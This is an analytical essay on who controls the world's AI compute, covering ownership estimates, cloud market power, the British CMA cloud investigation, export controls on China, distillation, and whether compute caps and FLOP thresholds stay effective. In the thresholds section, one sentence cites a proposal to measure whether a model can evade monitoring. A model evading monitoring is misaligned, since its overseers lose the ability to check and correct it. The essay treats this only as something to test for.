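Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, and defenders of markets and critics of private power disagree about how much power this gives the companies over other people. If it gives them little, the only concern is that customers may pay too much, which competition authorities can deal with as they would in any other industry. But if owners can decide which businesses survive, what scientists study or which laws a government dares to pass, lower prices would not address the complaint that people depend on the owners.

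Companies that own most of the compute might have market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing many customers. They might also influence research or politics. But a large company can be powerful for reasons that have little to do with chips. One test of whether its power comes from concentrated ownership is whether that power would disappear if a hundred companies owned the same chips.

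### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about a quarter of the total, mostly because of the chips it designs itself. Meta had about a tenth.

Nobody keeps a public register of chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers, usually around half. Epoch AI divides that share among the five companies using financial analysts' estimates and checks the results against what each company spends on equipment. It then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which give the five a larger share of all compute than of Nvidia's sales. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible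 inputs to see how much the result varies.

The five companies' combined share is more certain than the split among them, because Nvidia's statements constrain only the total. There is little evidence on Oracle, and Epoch AI has to assume that Amazon and Google bought similar amounts from Nvidia. The estimate also leaves out chips smuggled into China. An earlier version put the combined share at the start of 2024 at about 60 per cent instead of 63, so the current figure could plausibly be off by a few points.

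Both versions show the share rising, but the trend since then is unclear. Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled shipments of them between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google will have kept many of those, though Broadcom also planned to sell some to Anthropic.

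A combined share of 71 per cent sounds like control of the market, but five companies have that much control only if they act together. Suppose Google had 25 per cent, Meta 10, and the other three 12 each, with the rest spread among many small owners. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would then be:

HHI = 10,000 × (0.25² + 0.10² + 3 × 0.12²) ≈ 1,160

That is well below the American antitrust agencies' threshold of 1,800. But many of these chips are not for rent, so a start-up looking for chips has fewer large sellers to choose from than the ownership figures suggest. Epoch AI noted in early 2026, for example, that Meta had no cloud business.

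### Who uses them

The companies that own the most chips are often not the ones that use them to build the most capable models. Epoch AI estimated the total compute that five frontier developers were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
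| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time. OpenAI's share was about 11 per cent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips go into service about three months after Nvidia and others sell them. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share was roughly half.

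Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to the systems that determine what people see online. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates suggest that Meta used around half of its own to recommend posts and advertisements in mid-2025. Smaller developers, video generators, biology models and robots also need chips.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few AI laboratories control the world's compute, but much weaker evidence that the owners of the chips lack power. Google owns its chips whether it uses them to train Gemini, uses them to rank videos or rents them to a bank.

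The pattern may not last, either. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of running compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with about $6.8 billion in the whole of 2025. If the two companies started at 20 per cent and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world's, they would have about 80 per cent after five years. Other users might then struggle to get chips, even if no owner refused them.

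### Developers and the companies they rent from

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google, one of Anthropic's main suppliers, is also its rival.

Cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's models through their own services, and Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on those sales. These payments came to $360 million in 2025, or 8 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20 per cent of the revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models, but it has given OpenAI nothing from those sales since a renegotiation in April 2026. A developer may also be unable to use the chips that run such services for its own research.

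These harsh-looking terms don't prove that the cloud companies have much power. Any shop keeps part of the price of what it sells, and OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used. OpenAI may also have gained something else in the renegotiation.

Suppliers of computing power also depend on their largest customers. If Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers plausible, Anthropic was using about 58 per cent of the Trainium2 capacity that Amazon had deployed. Amazon could hardly have replaced such a large customer quickly. Nvidia told investors that a single AI company, almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue through the cloud companies that bought its chips.

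Both developers have also found more suppliers. OpenAI, which once relied mainly on Microsoft, signed contracts with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Its lease of SpaceX's Colossus 1 supports the defenders of markets, since SpaceX chose to rent to a competitor. But even with sellers competing, the shortage let them charge high prices. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of another data centre, more than twice its entire compute bill for 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price included a large premium.

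Large developers can therefore bargain with owners, at least when they have time to arrange an alternative. A start-up that wants 200 chips can't, because losing its business would barely affect a cloud company. Seeing the owners' contracts would be the best way to settle how much market power they have. If Google's own researchers got new chips months before outside customers who had offered to pay the full cost, or if small customers paid far more per H100-hour than the cost of serving them could explain, the case for market power would be strong. If prices stayed close to cost and outsiders got chips on equal terms, concentration would matter much less.

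### The British cloud investigation

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, had the power to demand some of this evidence for cloud computing in general. In July 2025 the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon's AWS each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market for basic computing and storage in Britain and the European Economic Area, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the three companies alone give:

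HHI = 10,000 × (0.30² + 0.30² + 0.05²) = 1,825

That market counts as highly concentrated by the American standard, although the ownership of AI chips worldwide probably does not.

A large market share does not prove market power, because a company can grow large by offering a better service. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found better evidence in profits and switching rates. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, which normally attracts competitors until the returns fall. Fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. Some were probably satisfied, and customers did praise the quality of the services, but the CMA also found that switching was expensive and technically difficult. As an illustration rather than an estimate of the actual overcharge, it calculated that British customers would overpay by about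 £500 million a year if prices were 5 per cent too high.

The CMA found that some of the companies' practices were not harming competition. It concluded that rivals could profitably match the discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount, and that free credits for new customers were not yet harmful.

Some of Microsoft's power came from its software. For certain products, Microsoft could charge AWS and Google more at wholesale than it charged its own cloud customers at retail. A hundred rival cloud companies with plenty of chips would face the same disadvantage, so breaking up the ownership of compute would not remove it.

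The findings also apply more to ordinary cloud computing, such as hosting a hospital's records or a shop's website, than to AI. The CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers. Few customers, mainly model developers, were renting AI chips, and those chips were not a substitute for ordinary cloud computing. But the CMA reached this view before the 2026 shortage, and it expected AI to matter more over time.

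The investigators wanted the CMA to consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on their cloud businesses. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose voluntary measures instead, and Kirkwood (2026) reports that this decision prompted debate about whether the regulator was doing enough. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to stop charging British customers to move their data out when they switch providers, to lower the charge for using several clouds at once, and to connect their data centres to rivals'.

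By October the companies had done most of this, according to the CMA, but customers still had trouble managing user logins across clouds and moving whole systems between them. The CMA could still open a formal investigation. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) call the end of exit fees "benignly unproductive" and would rather lawmakers tackle how the largest companies bundle their products.

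Microsoft told City AM that the cloud market "remains intensely competitive" and pointed to investment by Google and Oracle (*CMA launches investigation into Microsoft amid cloud contract crackdown*). But that investment mostly helps customers choosing a cloud for the first time.

The removal of exit fees should help show why so few customers switch. If far more than 1 per cent switch in the next year or two, the fees were a large part of the problem and were easy to fix. If switching stays rare and returns stay high, customers are probably stuck for other reasons. The CMA would also need to ask those who stayed whether they had turned down a better offer, and why. Its next update is due in spring 2027.

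### Universities and companies

One of the main reasons people think owning compute gives control over research is that companies have far more of it than universities. Harvard bought 384 H100 GPUs in 2023, and Princeton announced in 2024 that it would buy 300, as Stanford HAI reported. In the same week as Princeton's announcement, Meta said it would buy 350,000.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, published the same year, found that academic-only teams had become less common in topics that need a lot of compute, especially the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. It also found that academics were turning to models that companies had trained and released. But Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed many American AI researchers for *Resource Democratization*, and the answers went against the common belief that lack of compute held researchers back most.

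The gap between companies and universities remains. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from universities. The consulting firm BCG, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, now puts companies' share above 90 per cent. This measure somewhat favours companies, because a model can count as notable for being expensive or widely used. In a 2024 survey, a typical academic could use about four GPUs (graphics processors) at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing.

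Researchers can still publish with only a few GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the median accepted paper on large general-purpose models used four. The mean was 46, because a few papers used far more. Authors with more computing power tended to get more citations, but some highly cited papers came from institutions with little. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying papers from leading language-processing conferences.

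These results are more reassuring about careers than about research agendas, because a study of published papers can't include the experiments that nobody could afford to run. A professor with four GPUs might write a much-cited paper on a small model because she couldn't study how a large one behaves during training.

However, concentrated ownership probably doesn't cause much of this. If a hundred companies owned the world's chips, a professor with no cloud budget still could not rent them. Universities mainly lack money, and cheaper chips or larger grants would help no matter who owned the chips. Companies have more direct control over researchers who build on their released models, because they can stop releasing models or withhold the training data that a critic would need.

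A fair test of whether lack of compute shapes what researchers study would compare those who narrowly won a grant of compute with those who narrowly missed one. It does if the winners go on to ask different questions, and not just run bigger versions of the same experiments. To test whether the owners of compute influence research, someone could compare what researchers publish about a company before and after it starts or stops giving them chips.

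### Open-weight models

Companies with the most compute have not been able to keep their models' abilities to themselves for long. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on an index that combines many tests. The difference in scores was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking and defending computer systems.

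A delay of four months matters little to most users. A town council that lost access to a closed model could do much the same work with an open one, and a university laboratory could study the open model's inner workings, which developers of closed models usually do not allow. This weakens the claim that those who own most of the compute control what other people can do with AI or learn about it. The delay matters more to a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest closed model.

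Open-weight models do less to reduce dependence on the owners of chips, because the council would probably rent machines from a cloud company, perhaps one of the same five, to run its model. Developers of open-weight models can also withhold the weights of their next model.

Customers do not seem to treat open and closed models as interchangeable, either. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This may be partly because open-weight models are cheap or because foreign buyers distrust Chinese suppliers. Records of what customers did after losing access to a closed model would be better evidence. If most found a good substitute running on another company's chips within days, owners would have much less power over them than the 71 per cent suggests.

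### Political power

The evidence is weakest for political power. Meta uses its chips to help choose which posts billions of people see, which could influence an election. But Meta has this power mainly because it has the users, since a company with the same chips and no social network could not do this.

Governments are also customers of these companies and depend on their services. Microsoft and AWS appear to be the largest cloud providers to the British public sector, and the CMA has said that public bodies need to be able to switch suppliers to avoid relying too much on one. A minister might hesitate to confront a company whose cloud services run the tax system. That worry is reasonable, but showing that the power exists in practice would require an example of a minister backing down.

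Owners may also gain influence through their investment. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments favour business even when nobody lobbies them, because they need companies to invest and create jobs. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 per cent of American GDP, so a government has a lot to lose if the owners build elsewhere.

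The CMA's choice of voluntary measures would fit Lindblom's argument, since the government had told the regulator to support growth and its board took that into account. But the board also said, plausibly, that voluntary steps would bring results faster. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reported that in October the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software over the company's objections, which a regulator afraid of Microsoft would hardly have done.

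Researchers could test Lindblom's argument by comparing how regulators treat a company where it is about to build a large data centre with how they treat it where it is not. They would need the dates of investment announcements, records of officials' meetings and drafts of decisions that officials later softened. Governments could also publish how long each department would take to move to another cloud provider, which would show how much leverage a provider could gain by threatening to cut a department off.

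## Do restrictions on compute prevent harm, and who bears the cost?

Leaving compute to its owners has drawbacks, and so does letting governments restrict it. A restriction is justified only if it works. Under the proportionality test, a limit that does nothing to achieve its aim is unreasonable, however important the aim, and one that helps a little can justify only a small burden. A ban meant to prevent a war or human extinction needs evidence that it makes the disaster less likely, just as a cap on students' computing jobs needs evidence that it shortens the queue.

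The United States has applied export controls to China since October 2022, but no government has tried a cap like MIRI's. The evidence on caps therefore comes from how quickly developers learn to do more with less compute.

### Chips and models in China

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that the United States has about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites earlier Epoch AI estimates that roughly three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China.

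Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia because of the American restrictions. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* forecast that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If each H100-equivalent used 1,100 watts, as in OpenAI's data centres, that would power about 570,000 of them, more than a quarter of the roughly 2 million in China at the end of 2025. ByteDance may not fill all of that space with AI chips, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 may stop it from filling much of the rest.

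The gap between the two countries' models narrowed while the controls were in force. In February 2024, industry insiders told reporters that China was at least a year behind, and one investor said two to three years, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. By 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index. Insiders' impressions and test scores are different measures, but a change this large is probably real.

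It does not follow that the controls failed, because China might have caught up completely without them. A rough calculation shows how much a lead in chips could be worth. Suppose both countries know the same algorithms and put the same fraction of their chips into their largest training run. Suppose also that algorithms become six times as efficient each year, an estimate explained below, and that each country's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did. China could then match an American model once those gains had made up for having 7.2 times fewer chips:

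log 7.2 ÷ log (6 × 2.6) ≈ 0.72 years, or about nine months

The controls account for only part of that lead, since American companies would have bought a lot of chips anyway. So even in theory the controls delay the best Chinese model by less than nine months, and the observed gap is shorter. It looks short partly because it is measured between published models. Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies have stronger unreleased models.

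A lead in chips probably matters more for how much AI a country can run than for how good its best model is. An army that wants a million software agents working at once needs the chips to run them, even if it can download the model for free. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled leading American ones, CSIS argued that China still faced a persistent shortage of compute for this kind of use. If the United States aims to limit the scale of Chinese military AI, the controls may be working better than the comparison of models suggests.

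### A year with a gap in the rules

The controls have also never been as tight in practice as on paper. The Trump administration's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule left sellers and buyers unsure whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance confirming that the subsidiaries did need one, and had since 2023.

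Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a single anonymous supply-chain source who estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips passed through the loophole. Gomes describes a smuggling network, broken up by December 2025, that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. That is about 5,000 chips at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s. If the source is even roughly right, confusion about the rules let through far more chips than that network did.

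The guidance closed the gap, but it does not require data centres to stop using chips they already have. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says another gap remains because chip factories such as TSMC's no longer have to check as carefully whether a customer is a front for a Chinese company.

Whether export controls work depends partly on whether a government can apply them, though supporters can fairly say that nobody should judge a policy by a year in which it was barely applied. Ansari notes that the controls assume officials can check who is using a chip after its sale but provide no way to do so.

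Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that the Chinese government has spent nearly $100 billion since 2014 on a fund for the semiconductor industry. The fund began eight years before the controls, so the controls did not cause the policy, but they gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips. CSIS judged that Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia. If Huawei catches up, the United States will have lost both chip sales to China and its leverage.

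### Distillation

A developer with few chips can also distill a competitor's model, which means training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers to questions or demonstrations of tasks. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, NDTV, November 2026).

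In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because an American model answers a difficult question once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer many times.

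An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, because the official's account makes Chinese progress look like copying and the developers would like credit for their own work.

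The Shanghai project gives the developers some support, since Alibaba had to train a capable model before 10,750 examples could improve it. Distillation also doesn't remove the need for chips or reproduce everything the stronger model can do. But it could still make up much of the last few months' difference between a good model and one of the best. American companies could help settle the dispute by restricting much more tightly who collects their models' answers. If the gap then widened within a few months, the official was probably right.

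The answer affects whether chip controls are proportionate. If distillation is the main cause, stricter checks on a few American companies' heaviest customers might protect the American lead better than refusing chips to Malaysia, with less harm to bystanders. The checks would still burden honest customers, who would have to identify themselves, and some would lose access by mistake. The checks might also just push users to other models. Tobin writes that when OpenAI blocked Chinese users in July 2024, Chinese programmers were unfazed and turned to open-source models, at first mostly Meta's.

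### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its effect

Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach the same result for as long as anyone has measured it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a program to match the performance of a well-known 2012 image-recognition model took 44 times less compute by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year.

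Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a much faster rate for recent models. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a single capability score, C. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute, F, like this:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by adding compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of:

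exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the point at which MIRI's ban begins. After three years at that rate, an equally capable model would need:

10²⁴ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The new training run takes less than half the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, could do it in about a week.

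The estimate of six is very uncertain, because it depends on which of Meta's three families of models supplies k. The range runs from no improvement at all to 50 times a year. Small differences in the yearly rate make a great difference after three years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | About four years |
| 1.7 times (Hernandez and Brown) | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | About nine months |
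| 4 times (Ho and colleagues, Llama 2) | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | About three weeks |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | About a week |
| 20 times (Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About four hours |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, but say they lack the data to test this. If new methods help mainly at large scale, a cap that permits only small runs would stay effective longer than the estimates in the table.

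Evidence from inside a leading company suggests that algorithms matter a great deal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally guessed that the models took more.

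IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which duties under California's SB 53 begin. According to the article, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that a threshold at that level could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ instead since June. A sixfold yearly efficiency gain would offset that tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

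Other measures of training have problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that later training can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

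Kaplan would rather measure what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures track the danger more directly than FLOP or loss, but nobody can take them before training, which is why MIRI preferred compute.

### The answer from supporters of a cap

MIRI expected training to become more efficient, so its draft treaty bans research into efficiency and lets the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds. How long these measures delay a dangerous model depends on how well the research ban works. Suppose such a model would need 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the cap. If training became six times more efficient each year, the model could be trained within the cap after 2.6 years. If the research ban cut the yearly gain to 1.5 times, that would take more than 11 years.

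The ban might not achieve such a reduction. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms, and notes that finding better ones takes compute for experiments, so limiting compute would slow the search somewhat. But AI can also do part of the searching. METR, as thezvi quotes it, thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of Anthropic's recent speedup, and a cap on training alone would not stop that.

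Supporters of compute agreements disagree about how bad the news from Anthropic is. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that even with this year's better methods, matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. Another reader concluded that secret projects are easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

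That last conclusion seems right. A cap on compute can delay a dangerous model by a few years, which could help a lot if people used the time to learn how to make AI safe. But the cap can't hold indefinitely without the ban on research, so anyone who defends a long halt must also defend that ban and the loss of freedom to publish. Better hardware is unlikely to help in time. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

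### The people who pay

Countries outside the dispute can lose an industry. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most from the Diffusion Rule, because its data-centre capacity was set to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. That rule is gone, but Malaysia is one of the five countries on the bureau's new list. CSIS argues that telling such countries "you are not allowed to try" is very different from saying, as some people do, that they were never going to lead in AI.

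A fixed quota would have given these countries a smaller share of the world's compute each year. Fifty thousand H100s were 0.25% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and would be about 0.1% a year later if the stock grew 2.6-fold. The quota would still have allowed the same amount of computing, although CSIS complains that it would amount to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. With better algorithms, a country could use that computing to train a more capable model. So the quota would have become less useful for American security and more of a handicap for Malaysia.

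MIRI's cap would have little effect on universities at first, since a typical academic can use only about four GPUs at a time. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the treaty's members would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year to keep the same protection. An academic with four H100s would then need monitoring, and after two years so would anyone with a single H100.

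Ordinary users would lose the better models that a cap on compute prevented, but they could still expect existing abilities to get cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. Export controls can help American users during a shortage, because a chip that Nvidia may not sell to a buyer in Shanghai goes to another customer. The controls harm Chinese hospitals and students, who have no vote in the United States.

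Gomes argues that restrictions can also leave officials knowing less about how people use AI, because people who lose legal access may turn to unsupervised suppliers. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows how easily people ignore an office rule, but it is weaker evidence about whether someone can quietly obtain thousands of chips. Gomes's argument is much stronger for downloadable models than for large clusters.

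### Whether restrictions favour the largest owners

Rules often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. To get the widest approval under the Diffusion Rule, a company had to meet 19 requirements, on matters from guarding chips in transit to vetting staff. CSIS points out that large American cloud companies already did much of this as routine, so the rule added less to their costs than to those of smaller companies. Applicants from the middle tier also had to show that they were cutting their suppliers' ties to China, which was expensive for those that had built their networks with cheap Chinese equipment.

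The same rule restrained some of the largest companies, though. Oracle planned to spend $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably put the company over the rule's 7 per cent limit for a single country.

The current five-country rule, which exempts American companies, favours large owners more clearly. A Malaysian start-up that can't wait months for chips will rent from Amazon, and each such choice gives hyperscalers a slightly larger share of the region's compute.

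David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, saying it could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In October he had warned that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

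Sacks estimated that the leading models used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than a tenth of that, so the threshold is closer to the frontier than he thought. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. But Sacks is right that any fixed threshold will cover smaller companies as they buy more compute. Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain revenue, as Illinois does, although a small company can also build something dangerous.

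A cap on training could also protect the largest developers from competition. MIRI's draft treaty would let them keep selling models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while forbidding newcomers to train anything as large. OpenAI could sell its existing models for years without fear that a start-up would train a better one, until better algorithms let start-ups catch up with less compute. The draft is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it would still leave customers dependent on OpenAI. A government that joined such a treaty would have good reason to make the incumbents serve everyone on equal terms.

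### What success would look like

The shrinking gap in months between American and Chinese models is poor evidence about whether export controls work, because the controls' stated purpose is to keep dangerous military abilities from a rival. Better evidence would be intelligence showing that the Chinese army had delayed or shrunk an AI project because it lacked chips. Governments seldom publish such intelligence, but a legislature's intelligence committee could ask to see it before renewing the controls.

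The remote-access rule allows a more public test, because some Chinese developers had relied on rented chips in Southeast Asia while others relied mostly on chips at home. If the rule works, the developers that rented abroad should fall behind the others during 2027, releasing models less often or placing tighter limits on their users. If both groups progress at the same rate, either the renters have found other chips or the chips mattered less than the US government believed. Researchers would need to allow for distillation, which could hide a shortage of chips.

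A cap is harder to test because, if no catastrophe happens, we can't tell whether the cap prevented one or was unnecessary. But inspectors could at least measure whether the cap was slowing AI progress by testing the most capable model legally trained under it each year. If those models improved as fast as models did before the treaty, the cap would be failing.

The rule's burdens should be recorded too. The bureau could publish how long it takes to decide each licence, how often it refuses, and how large the applicants are. If small Malaysian operators wait nine months while their customers move to American companies, officials should have to weigh that against whatever the rule has achieved.

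## Which rule divides scarce compute fairly?

Even without government restrictions, a cluster can have too few chips for the people who use it, so somebody has to decide how to divide them. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes such a division fair, and computer scientists have written allocation rules that software can apply thousands of times a day.

### Broome's theory of fairness

The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. He uses "claim" much as egalitarians do, to mean something that others owe to a particular person. Piller's example, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, is students' claim to proper teaching.

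Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes the rule as a formula. If Sᵢ is the strength of person i's claim and there are G units to divide:

share of person i = G × Sᵢ ÷ ΣS

Suppose two students have claims to 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). If their claims are equally strong, each should get 500. If one claim is three times as strong as the other, the student with the stronger claim should get 750 and the other 250.

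Some goods lose their value when people divide them. Half a donor heart is useless, and Sharadin points out that even $1,000 is indivisible for someone who needs all of it to pay for an operation. Compute can be like this when a deadline is close. Suppose each student needs 800 of the 1,000 hours to train a model by Friday, and a half-trained model is no use to either. Broome would hold a lottery, giving each student a chance in proportion to the strength of her claim. Without the deadline, they could save their progress and take turns.

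Broome considers a lottery only second best. Giving both students the same chance is fair, but the result is still unfair because only one of them gets the hours. As Piller explains, the only perfectly fair choice would be to give the hours to neither, because Broome treats fairness purely as a comparison between people. Broome did not recommend leaving the machines idle, though, because he thought that people also have a duty to satisfy claims and that the good a cluster can do may outweigh some unfairness.

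The philosopher Brad Hooker objected in 2005 to giving weak claims any chance. Suppose a woman needs a medicine to save her life, and a man needs the same medicine to save his little finger. If a life matters about a thousand times as much as a finger, Broome's formula seems to require a lottery that gives the man about one chance in a thousand. Hooker thought it completely fair to give the woman the medicine without a lottery.

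Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require a lottery here, because the unfairness of denying the person with the weaker claim a chance must be weighed against the unfairness that would result if that person won. If a lottery would give the two people chances of 51 and 49 per cent, taking away the 49 per cent chance is the greater unfairness, since a win for the weaker claim would hardly be unfair. If the chances would be 90 and 10 per cent, the loss of the small chance matters less than the risk of a very unfair result. Broome recommended lotteries when claims are equal or roughly equal.

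This reply succeeds, but it makes the theory less exact than the formula suggests, because somebody has to judge how close two claims must be before drawing lots is fair. A hospital modelling an outbreak should go ahead of a student doing a practice run, but two students with the same deadline could reasonably draw lots.

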